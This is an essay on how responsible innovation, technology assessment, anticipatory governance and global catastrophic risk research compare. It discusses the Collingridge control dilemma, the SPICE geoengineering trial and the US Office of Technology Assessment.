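# Responsible innovation, emerging-technology governance and global catastrophic risk: how the fields compare and where they overlap

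## The shared problem of steering technologies whose effects are not yet known

Responsible innovation, technology assessment, anticipatory governance and emerging-technology governance are overlapping fields of research and practice. All four deal with how a society decides whether to fund a technology, how to design it and what uses to permit before anyone knows what will happen once millions of people have it. Research on global catastrophic risk concerns the worst things that could happen to humanity as a whole. It developed largely apart from the other fields, although many of the dangers it covers would also come from new technologies.

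### The control dilemma

The usual statement of the problem is the control dilemma, or Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To prevent harm from a technology, people need to know about the harm and have the power to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom have both at once. While a technology is young, its design is easy to change, but its makers and regulators know too little about its social effects to justify a restriction. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

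To explain why control gets slower, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer (2018), writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), point to the money that developers and users have already sunk into a technology, and to path dependence, in which earlier choices narrow later ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political reason. The benefits of an innovation tend to come quickly and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to come late and be spread thinly across everyone. By the time the harms are plain, the people who benefit have organised to defend those benefits.

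The motor car was one of Collingridge's own cases. In 1905 a Royal Commission reviewed Britain's motor car laws. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) excerpts a list of points in which an officer of the Automobile Club and the Motor Union named dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. He represented motorists, so he may have preferred to talk about dust, but it was a real grievance on unsealed roads. According to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*, the commission's 24 proposals included a vehicle tax to pay for road improvements and a limit of 5 mph for certain heavy vehicles. *The Dust Nuisance*, an article of 1912, describes dustless road surfaces all over the country, paid for mainly out of motor taxation, and likens the car's opponents to Canute ordering back the tide. Early governance therefore dealt with the harm people could see by rebuilding the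 roads to suit the car, which presumably made the car harder to restrict afterwards.

Other harms were discovered only after cars were widespread. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace Los Angeles smog to car exhaust until the 1950s. Road deaths were already plain to see, but restricting cars had become difficult. *Traffic in Towns*, a British report from the early 1960s, gives 6,709 road deaths for 1962, including 761 children. It also forecasts that the number of cars would more than quadruple by 2010, and observes that car-owners would soon be a majority of the electorate, making governments increasingly preoccupied with their wishes. A minister in 1905 could have restricted cars with far less political opposition, but would have had to justify doing so by complaints about dust.

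*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues, from the record of the decades since Collingridge wrote, that his dilemma is strong for some technologies and weak for others, so it does not prove that control must fail. The history of the car supports this. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, and did much the same with other sources of pollution. When a new technology does harm by a familiar route, such as the gases from burning fuel, regulators can foresee the damage without understanding everything about the technology. The slow and bitter cases have mostly been those in which scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, as with smog or the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists identified in the 1970s. However, the article counts late control as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly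 while regulators catch up.

Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma was corrigibility rather than better forecasts. He wanted people to be able to discover that a decision was mistaken and still correct it. Genus and Stirling list the strategies he proposed, which include keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment before it becomes complete. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large plants. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument.

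### Emerging technologies and their governance

There is no agreed definition of an emerging technology. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) searched the titles of academic publications for the term and its variants. They found 2,201 publications but, after sifting these and their references, identified only 12 studies that had contributed to a definition. From those studies they drew five attributes: an emerging technology is radically new in its method or function, grows relatively fast, is coherent enough to persist as a recognisable thing, could have a considerable impact on the economy and society, and is still uncertain and ambiguous in its impact. Because this definition places the most prominent impact in the future, any technology that fits it is at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when it is still easy to change but little is known about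 its effects.

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) gives synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, advanced materials, neurotechnologies and quantum technologies as current examples. Rotolo and colleagues suggest that the technologies grouped under broad labels like "nanotechnology" might be better treated separately, since they differ in their uses, makers and uncertainties. This matters to regulators because a rule that targets a loose label can catch harmless work and miss dangerous work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of clumsy laws against cloning, which researchers easily got round.

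Governance is broader than regulation, which usually means binding rules that a state enforces. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer define technology governance as the exercise of "political, economic and administrative authority" over the development, spread and operation of technology, and they include the activities of firms, civil society organisations and communities of practice. They also include the political scientist David Guston's view that governance happens in the choices researchers make in laboratories and in how people use a technology.

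Many bodies help govern research on a dangerous virus. A funding body decides whether to pay for the work. The laboratory's institution may send the plan to a review board, a professional code of conduct sets out what colleagues expect of a responsible scientist, and if a company owns the laboratory, its safety policy also applies. A journal editor then decides whether to publish the results. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) assigns a role to all of these bodies and to national governments. Many journals check manuscripts for possible misuse, but they do so voluntarily and inconsistently, and no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits, so a paper that one journal rejects could well appear in another.

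Dual-use research, the subject of that guidance, has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) describe how Australian researchers modified mousepox, which normally does not kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice immune to the original version.

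### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. This definition goes back to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and it doesn't specify how much harm is enough. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found several numerical thresholds in use and none that everyone accepts. Bostrom and Ćirković mention 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation, a research funder, set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, and a later group of researchers set it at a quarter. The choice of threshold determines whether the 1918 influenza qualifies. On the highest estimate, it killed 100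 million people, which is ten times the 10 million threshold but only about 5.4% of the people then alive.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Most authors treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk. They differ from other global catastrophic risks in that humanity could not recover. Sundaram and Mani count the fourteenth-century Black Death among the very few events in history to have passed the 10% mark for a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered from it. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. The death toll alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild, but a worldwide collapse that left many people alive would qualify if their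 descendants could never recover.

Most of this research is about human technology rather than natural threats such as asteroids. Beckstead and Ord argue that the danger from technology is probably much greater than the danger from nature. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be (1 − 1/500)<sup>2,000</sup>, which is less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore very likely lower than 1 in 500 per century, provided it has not changed over time. No comparable record exists for technological risks. Nuclear weapons were the first technology with which people could have destroyed most of the world's population, and they have existed for less than one century, during which the superpowers came close to using them on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord rightly call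 this evidence tentative, because the nuclear record is too short to set a similar upper limit on technological risk and doesn't show how high that risk is.

### The fields and the people who work in them

Responsible innovation is the field and practice of building foresight, reflection, public involvement and a willingness to change course into research and innovation. Its usual point of reference is a framework that Jack Stilgoe and colleagues published in 2013, and the European Union's policy version is called responsible research and innovation (RRI). Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform public decisions or the technology's design. Practitioners of anticipatory governance try to build a society's capacity to handle many possible futures of a technology, without predicting which one will occur. Emerging-technology governance covers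 the laws, standards, codes and institutions that steer new technologies, and the study of how well they do so. Researchers on global catastrophic risk study how a worldwide disaster or human extinction could happen and how to prevent it. Some of them take seriously the vulnerable world hypothesis, a conjecture that some future invention could devastate civilisation by default.

Social scientists, lawyers and policy scholars do most of the work on responsible innovation, technology assessment and the two kinds of governance. Many come from science and technology studies, Collingridge's field, which examines how social choices shape science and technology and how these in turn shape society. They publish in journals such as *Research Policy* and often write for parliaments, research funders and bodies like the OECD.

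The people who study catastrophic risk are mostly philosophers, risk analysts and technical researchers. Sundaram and Mani trace the field back to scientists alarmed by the atomic bomb, such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein. Philosophers, especially Bostrom, developed its concepts in the early 2000s, and researchers from a wider range of disciplines have joined since. The field is still small. A search of the Scopus database up to 2024 found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", though these counts miss much of the work, which circulates in reports, online forums and shared documents. This may be one reason why scholars of innovation, who rely on journals, took little notice of the field for so long.

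The fields were never completely separate. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers met to consider fears about the long-term future of their field and came away largely sceptical of them. Beckstead and Ord, who write about catastrophic risk, objected that the panel had included no one who held those fears and had given no reasons for its scepticism. They based their criticism on responsible innovation, which recommends that experts include outsiders in such discussions.

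This raises two questions. The first is how the fields differ in what they fear, whom they consult and what they would have a government or laboratory do, since fields that all start from the control dilemma may still reach different conclusions. The second is whether tools built for ordinary harms still work for catastrophic ones. Regulators of the car could learn from smog and casualty figures and then tighten the rules, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards. Even a clean record is hard to interpret. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses the early recombinant DNA experiments, which combined genetic material from different organisms, and the high-energy particle colliders that a few physicists feared could destroy the Earth. In both cases experts assessed the danger, the research went ahead and nothing terrible happened, but the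 article leaves open whether that was good management or luck.

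## Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is an attempt to use the early stage of the control dilemma, while a technology is still easy to change. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016), in *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, trace the debate to the 2000s and set out the advocates' case. Research normally has to pass a risk assessment, an ethics committee and some commercial appraisal. Advocates argue that if many more people could influence research from the start, new technologies would fit better with what society wants and some past mistakes would not recur.

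### Two definitions

René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, published one of the earliest and most cited definitions of responsible research and innovation (RRI) in 2011. He described RRI as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other members of society respond to one another. They aim to make both the process and its "marketable products" ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable, so that scientific and technological advances fit properly into society.

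Two years later, the British scholars Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined responsible innovation more briefly, in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the ...".

Von Schomberg was writing within European policy, where governments fund research partly so that firms will have something to sell. He assumes in his definition that innovation ends in a product on a market. The definition also provides a test, which is whether the product is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. To judge desirability, he has looked to goals that governments have already agreed on, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Stilgoe and his co-authors mention neither products nor markets in their definition. It covers research that may never lead to a product, and it allows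 for the conclusion that nobody should develop a technology at all. But "taking care of the future" gives a funder very little to check a project against.

The two positions have since moved closer. Von Schomberg (2020) said in an interview in *Responsible Innovation* that the main characteristic of his approach was to direct or redirect innovation towards socially desirable objectives, a broader aim than making products acceptable.

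### From products to purposes

Regulators mostly ask about products, such as whether a chemical is toxic or how a drug's risks and benefits compare. Stilgoe and his co-authors wanted researchers to face questions about process and purpose too. Process questions concern how the work is done, including who controls it, who takes part, who sets the standards and who will be responsible if something goes wrong. Purpose questions concern why anyone is doing the work, who stands to gain and what the alternatives are.

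They took these questions from an analysis of 17 public dialogues on science and technology in the United Kingdom, in which members of the public discussed new fields of research. Participants asked about safety, but also about the researchers' motives and whether anyone would be in charge. No risk assessment can answer the last two questions. Such questions matter for the control dilemma because a funder can ask what a project is for when it receives the application, long before there is a product to test.

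The framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

Anticipation means asking "what if?" while a design is still easy to change. Researchers consider what is plausible as well as what is likely, including uses they don't intend. One technique is to write scenarios. A team describes several futures in which people use the technology, then looks for present choices that would lead towards the bad ones. Anticipatory governance centres on this kind of exercise. A team fails at anticipation if it plans around a single forecast, especially its own hopeful one, or if it considers only harms that people can already see, as a commission on the motor car would have done if it had dealt only with dust.

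Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and accept that other people may see the problem differently. An engineer may see a planet-cooling device as insurance, while a campaigner sees it as an excuse to keep burning coal. Researchers who obtain ethical approval and never again ask why they are doing the work are not being reflexive, even if they break no rules. Socio-technical integration research is one technique for encouraging reflexivity, in which a social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory for some weeks and asks the researchers about their decisions as they make them. The framework also expects institutions to be reflexive, so universities and funders should examine what they reward.

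Inclusion means involving people other than the experts and their sponsors. Organisers of a citizens' jury, for example, recruit a small group of the public to hear from experts, question them and make recommendations. Stilgoe and his co-authors would judge such an exercise by how early it happens, how diverse the group is and how serious the discussion is. Organisers who consult people only after settling the design, or mainly to win their acceptance, would fail most or all of these tests.

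Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction because of what the other three activities reveal. The stage gate is one technique for it. Failure is easiest to recognise on this dimension, as when a team writes its scenarios, listens to its jury and then does exactly what it had planned. Collingridge's corrigibility comes closest to this dimension, and both depend on somebody having the power to change or stop the work.

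### The SPICE project

The 2013 paper also includes a case study of the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project. Its researchers were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories, but one part, the "testbed", was an outdoor trial of a possible delivery system. The team planned to raise a tethered helium balloon to one kilometre and pump water up to it through a hose. Scientific American's *Canceled* gives the amount as about 150 litres, or roughly two baths. According to *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*, the trial was meant to explore the engineering problems and test how accurately computer models could predict the movements of the hose and balloon.

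The SPICE trial was to release water as a mist that would evaporate before it reached the ground. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* records a strong consensus among the scientists, their universities and outside observers that the trial was not particularly risky and broke no established ethical rules. It became controversial because it was, in the researchers' own words, the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* describes SPICE as the first large project of its kind to propose an outdoor experiment, and notes a wider fear that such research could distract politicians from cutting emissions. Questions about the purpose of the research were harder to answer than the product question of whether the water was harmful.

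The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British funder of applied science, had made the trial subject to a stage gate. As Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains in its summary of the paper, an independent panel would assess the team's response to a set of criteria and advise the research councils whether the trial should go ahead, and on what conditions. There were five criteria. The team had to show that:

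1. it had identified the risks and would keep them to an acceptable level;
2. the trial complied with the relevant regulations;
3. it would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. it had described possible applications and impacts, and had ways of reviewing them;
5. it had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on risk and regulation, the two matters an ordinary safety review would have covered, and asked for more work on the other three.

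In mid-September 2011 the team announced that the trial would take place in October. On 29 September the funder postponed it "to allow time for more engagement with stakeholders", as *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed Until Spring* (Fecht, 2011) reported. Journalists expected Matt Watson, the project's lead scientist, to be upset. In *Testbed delay* (2011), on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, he replied that the panel had recommended the delay, that the SPICE scientists and engineers supported it, and that he was looking forward to the conversations. He added that environmental organisations wanted to talk but had been very wary in early discussions, because they did not want to weaken their case for cutting carbon dioxide. They would need to be able to take part without seeming to endorse the research, so inclusion depended partly on their willingness as well as on being invited.

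The team called off the trial in 2012, and Watson gave three reasons in a statement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). First, no international agreements governed such experiments, and to him personally even a harmless model at one-twentieth scale felt premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, a patent application filed before anyone had proposed SPICE described the delivery technology. Third, discussing both problems properly would take time, and the results would become less useful as the project neared its end, so a further postponement would amount to a cancellation.

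The patent had been handled badly, although nobody accused its holders of wrongdoing. Two of the people named on the application were on the SPICE team. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the funders knew about the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant. The project team did not learn the details until a year into the work, and Watson wrote that they caused many members "significant discomfort". The team had agreed not to profit from its results. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, defended the application as normal engineering practice. He said any income would go to charity and he would worry more if oil companies held the patents. None of the five criteria mentioned patents, so the gate missed one of the issues that led to the trial's cancellation, even though the funders already knew about it.

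Other people involved explained the cancellation differently. Hunt said that EPSRC had never given the go-ahead, that it had "taken a very long time" and that the team was tired of waiting. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, thought the uncleared stage gate was enough reason to postpone the trial, but he regretted the cancellation. Watson's doubts and the funder's slowness probably both contributed. If so, SPICE is weaker evidence for the stage gate than its reputation suggests. The panel imposed conditions that an ordinary safety review would not have, and the funder acted on them. But nobody ever decided, after the discussion the panel had asked for, whether the trial was a good idea.

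The rest of SPICE went ahead, but without the trial the team lost a chance to check its models against a real balloon and tested kites instead. Hunt argued that geoengineering will probably be cheap enough for some country to try it without international agreement, and that it would be better to have done careful research by then. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, doubted that the balloon system would work and would have liked to see it tried for that reason, though he called the trial an optional extra.

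When researchers presented the trial to members of the public in workshops, the participants were less hostile than the controversy might suggest. *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering* reports a "reluctant acceptance" of the research and a demand for international governance of whatever came next. Watson had also named the lack of international agreements as a problem, but neither he nor EPSRC could have solved it.

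Much of the published analysis of SPICE comes from people who took part in it. The paper was written by people who had worked alongside the project, and in 2016 Murphy and colleagues noted that the only critical reflections then available on EPSRC, responsible innovation and SPICE came from scholars who had been directly involved. These scholars may well have judged the project fairly, but they had reason to want the framework's best-known trial to look instructive.

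### Adoption by funders in Britain and the European Union

EPSRC had taken up responsible innovation before SPICE became controversial. By around 2010 it was funding synthetic biology, nanotechnology, robotics and geoengineering as well as traditional physics and chemistry. Staff told Murphy and colleagues that this change had made them think about how to manage potentially disruptive research, and they often brought up the public fight over agricultural biotechnology. In 2010 Owen began presenting his ideas to the council's Societal Issues Panel, an advisory group on public opinion whose members included Macnaghten. One official recalled that the panel discussed geoengineering at the same meeting as the results of a responsible innovation pilot in nanotechnology, so the link between the framework and SPICE was partly a coincidence of scheduling.

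EPSRC published its policy in October 2013, with four memorable verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA). The first two correspond closely to the first two dimensions of the 2013 framework, while "engage" replaces inclusion and "act" replaces responsiveness. The changes are small, but engaging people is a looser requirement than including them, since a good public lecture can engage an audience. "Act" is plainer than "responsiveness", and EPSRC used it to mean that researchers should let the other three activities influence the direction of their work. The council kept the framework after it became part of UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, in 2018.

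The European Commission took a different approach, making responsible research and innovation (RRI) manageable by dividing it into policy "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and, in some versions, governance. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), von Schomberg expected RRI to be a cross-cutting issue in Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020, and admitted that it had no agreed definition. In November 2014, participants at a conference in Rome issued the Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe, which called on European institutions, national governments and research organisations to align research with society's values, needs and expectations.

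The keys and the dimensions measure different things. An administrator can count the women on a team or check whether its articles are free to read, which is useful in a programme with thousands of projects. However, a project could do well on all these measures without anyone asking what the technology was for. In the case of SPICE, free articles and a balanced team would not have settled the argument over whether to test geoengineering hardware outdoors. The keys also do not always serve the public as the Commission intended. Raúl Tabarés argues that open access, one of the easiest keys to measure, has strengthened the hold of a few commercial publishers over academic work.

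Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated even keys such as ethics, open access and public engagement. RRI then became less of a policy priority. The Commission did not renew Science with and for Society, which had funded most of the dedicated work on RRI under Horizon 2020, in the successor programme, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027). In a 2021 review, Owen, René von Schomberg and Macnaghten called the decade of RRI an unfinished journey.

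Responsible innovation has done better as an academic subject. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024) reviewed just over 300 articles from the first ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* and sorted them into four styles: theory, empirical study, evaluation, and direct intervention in research or policy. Most articles combined more than one style. Studies had also spread beyond Europe and North America to Africa, Asia, Australia and South America. The reviewers run the journal, and they aimed to map the scholarship rather than judge its theories and methods. Their review is therefore good evidence that the field has grown, but it doesn't show how often researchers or companies changed what they were doing.

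### The charge of vagueness

Critics have said from the beginning that responsible innovation can mean almost anything, and its founders partly agreed. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012) wrote that the idea may "intuitively feel right" but lacked clarity in its definition, its practice and its motivation at the policy level. Twelve years later, Fisher and colleagues still called it underdetermined and contested. Their sample of related concepts and approaches from the journal has more than 60 entries and seems to cover almost any well-meaning activity in science policy, including citizen science, corporate social responsibility, the precautionary principle and sustainability.

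Fisher and colleagues think it vital to keep room for many versions of responsible innovation, provided that scholars argue rigorously about which are better. Murphy and colleagues offer a more interesting defence of this variety, using the historian Peter Galison's theory of trading zones. Galison argued that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in twentieth-century physics, who thought about their subject differently, worked together by developing simplified shared languages, somewhat like the pidgins that grow up between trading peoples. Two physicists with rival theories could agree on a basic description of the same image of particle tracks, which was enough to let the work continue. On this view, the term "responsible innovation" lets engineers, social scientists and funding officials cooperate without first settling what responsibility is. Murphy and colleagues conclude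 that better local coordination between these groups is a sensible goal for now, and it is a much more modest one than steering technology on behalf of society.

I expect a loose shared vocabulary is enough to start a conversation, but auditors and funders deciding whether to release money need something more definite. For SPICE, EPSRC wrote five criteria. The Commission used the keys, but in doing so lost much of what made responsible innovation distinctive. The vagueness of the idea therefore seems to matter less than how well somebody translates it into conditions for a particular project.

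### The charge of capture

Other critics say that responsible innovation has been absorbed by the institutions it was supposed to challenge. Lucien von Schomberg and Blok (2020), in *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis*, argue that the social purpose of responsible innovation conflicts with the pursuit of economic growth, which drives most innovation policy. They find the same conflict within the field, where authors who want to serve the public interest still tend to think of innovation as ending in a market.

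Several articles in the issue develop this charge. Frost, Braun and Kropp ran exercises based on socio-technical integration research with people in the middle stages of innovation. They found that participants treated marketability as the precondition for every other goal, so social and environmental values counted only when they fitted a product that would sell. Rodríguez, Urueña and Ibarra examined anticipation in EU research policy. They argue that RRI was supposed to open a debate about the purposes of innovation, but that non-negotiable economic aims limited that debate from the start. Penttilä argues that appeals to responsibility can hide political conflict. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are desirable, and she thinks frameworks need an openly political account of responsibility for those decisions to be legitimate.

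One reply is that a framework can change things only if it works inside existing institutions. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, argues that people must be able to apply their values when and where doing so can make a difference. A critic who stays outside the laboratory keeps her independence, but the researchers may never hear from her. René von Schomberg's more radical answer is to redirect innovation itself. The headline of his 2020 interview calls for universities and public research institutes to be "radically adapted".

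Van den Hoven is right that access is needed, but it did not solve the problem that Frost, Braun and Kropp describe, since they too worked with innovators mid-project. SPICE had advantages that most commercial projects lack. A public body held the money, the lead scientist had doubts, and the team had promised not to profit from the results. As Hunt put it, "It's their money", and the team could not spend it on work the funder had forbidden. A company that funds its own research for profit has no such funder, so any comparable gate would have to come from its managers, its investors or the law.

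## Technology assessment and anticipatory governance

Legislators who want to put such a gate into law have to understand the technology well enough to set the gate's conditions. Technology assessment began as a way to help legislators gain that understanding. Its first practitioners tried to supply the knowledge that, according to the control dilemma, is missing early in a technology's development, and they left the decisions to politicians. Later practitioners worked more closely with the people who design technologies, and some of those who developed anticipatory governance went into laboratories.

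### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress complained that they had to vote on large technical programmes without independent advice. Many proposals came from the President's agencies, whose own experts testified in favour of them. Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In 1972 Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA's basic function under its founding act was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

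The chair of any congressional committee could ask the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for an assessment, including at the request of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's governing board could also order one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The board's voting members were six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, so neither party could set the agenda alone. OTA's staff called the board "unique and vital" and dedicated their last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) to it.

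Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the office's final decade, and OTA relied heavily on contractors for specialist knowledge. Staff and contractors together produced about 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents. The main reports set out the issues for Congress without recommending a particular policy. Committees requested the work, but OTA released its finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, as The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* explains. This meant that a committee chair could not withhold findings they disliked.

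Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, their Senate policy committee suggested that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congressman Amo Houghton thanked its more than 200 staff in a Congressional Record tribute, *In Memoriam* (1995).

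According to the Congressional Research Service, criticisms of OTA probably contributed to its closure, though the immediate cause was a change of majority in Congress. Some critics thought that OTA was biased, had too few ways of hearing from the public and dealt with ethical questions inconsistently. Others complained that it was slow, since a full assessment often took more than a year and Congress might vote long before it was ready. That complaint was stronger than the objections about cost and duplication. OTA's budget in its last full year was $21.3 million, and opponents had made the charge of duplication before OTA existed. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget contained nothing.

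### Who does the work now

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over most of the former role of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a specialist science team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, with 32 assessments over the same period.

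One of these assessments examined the use of machine learning to forecast storms, floods and wildfires. GAO found that machine learning was making forecasts faster and better, but that gaps in the data could make them less accurate in rural areas. It offered five policy options, including filling those gaps, and, like OTA, left the choice to Congress. GAO often starts assessments on its own initiative so that several committees can use the results, which may avoid some of the delay that damaged OTA. It also publishes two-page explainers that take about three months to produce.

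In April 2026 GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, gave senators a list of 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. The list, in Brown (2026), *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, includes fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and the origins of pandemics. GAO had also begun to publish papers on technologies further from use, such as neural implants for human enhancement. Technology assessment in Washington still depends on an annual vote in Congress, as it did in 1995. Brown warned that even if Congress granted her budget request, GAO as a whole would have about 10% fewer staff than at the end of 2024.

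Several European parliaments set up similar offices while the US Office of Technology Assessment was open and kept them after it closed. They differ mainly in who writes the reports. In France, members of both houses sit on the parliamentary office and lead its studies. The British Parliament employs a small staff to write short briefings, while the German Bundestag contracts the work to a research institute. The Dutch Rathenau Institute is also tasked with encouraging public debate. Politicians are more likely to use a study they have led, but an outside institute can more easily reach conclusions that its readers dislike.

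None of these offices can require a company or laboratory to change anything. They give legislators better information early, which addresses the knowledge half of the control dilemma, but legislators still have to act on that information.

### Citizens, designers and researchers

In participatory technology assessment, members of the public rather than experts reach the conclusions. The best-known form is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s. Organisers recruit about 15 people with no special knowledge of the subject. The panel spends two weekends learning about the technology and choosing its questions. It then questions experts in public for several days, writes a report and presents it to politicians and the press.

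The main difference from OTA is that experts answer the questions but don't write the report. This addresses the complaint about public input and makes it harder for specialists to treat a dispute about values as a technical matter. But 15 people cannot represent a country, and the organisers influence the result by choosing the topic and the experts. Danish politicians also had no duty to follow a panel's advice. After 2011 the board lost its state funding and became an independent foundation.

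Constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands, brings people in while designers are still making choices. Johan Schot and Arie Rip described three strategies for it in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997):

- **Technology forcing.** A government sets a requirement that existing products cannot meet and leaves firms to find a way. In 1970, for example, the US Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in some car emissions before manufacturers knew how to achieve them.
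- **Strategic niche management.** Developers try a technology in a small, protected market, such as electric cars in one town, so that users and makers can learn from it before it spreads.
- **Places for dialogue.** Somebody arranges regular meetings between a technology's makers and the people it will affect, and the makers adjust the design in response.

The second strategy is close to Collingridge's advice to keep systems small and easy to change. Constructive assessment also gives users and affected groups some influence over the product, which a report to parliament does not. Its weakness is that it relies on firms choosing to cooperate, unless a government forces them to.

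Constructive assessment is mostly about product design. Real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in a 2002 article of that name, starts even earlier, with choices in the research that comes before any product. They wanted social scientists to work alongside a research programme from its beginning and report back while its researchers could still use the findings. The social scientists would study how society had handled similar technologies, map who was researching what, follow the views of the public and the media, and assess possible effects.

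### The genome project's separate ethics programme

Anticipatory governance was partly a reaction to the Human Genome Project. When the US part of the project began in 1990, its funding agencies set aside between 3% and 5% of the budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The money paid ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to study issues such as genetic privacy and discrimination by employers. This funding made the programme one of the largest ever funders of ethics research.

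ELSI researchers could study what insurers might do with genetic information, for example, but they worked alongside the science and had no formal role in deciding what the laboratories sequenced or how. Guston and Sarewitz saw this as the flaw in ELSI, because findings that reach only other ethicists cannot influence the research.

Keeping ethicists separate from the laboratory has some merit, because those who don't depend on its goodwill can criticise it more freely. The worst fears about the genome project concerned later uses of the results, which legislators could deal with by law. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds, after years of debate to which ELSI scholars had contributed. An ethicist at the sequencing bench would probably not have achieved more. The case for building ethics into research is much stronger when the danger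 lies in the experiment itself, as with the modified mousepox virus, which would already have existed by the time an outside scholar published an article on the work.

### Anticipatory governance and its three capacities

Anticipatory governance grew out of real-time assessment, largely in American centres that studied the social side of nanotechnology. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The last phrase refers to the early stage of the control dilemma. Guston compares building this capacity to practising a skill, which is useful even when nobody knows exactly what it will be needed for.

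Anticipatory governance involves three capacities, all named in the subtitle of Barben, Fisher and colleagues' *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008). Foresight is imagining and examining several plausible futures. Engagement is the exchange of views between researchers, policymakers and the public, ideally before opinions become fixed. Integration is bringing social and natural scientists together in the research, so that the natural scientists consider its wider context as they work.

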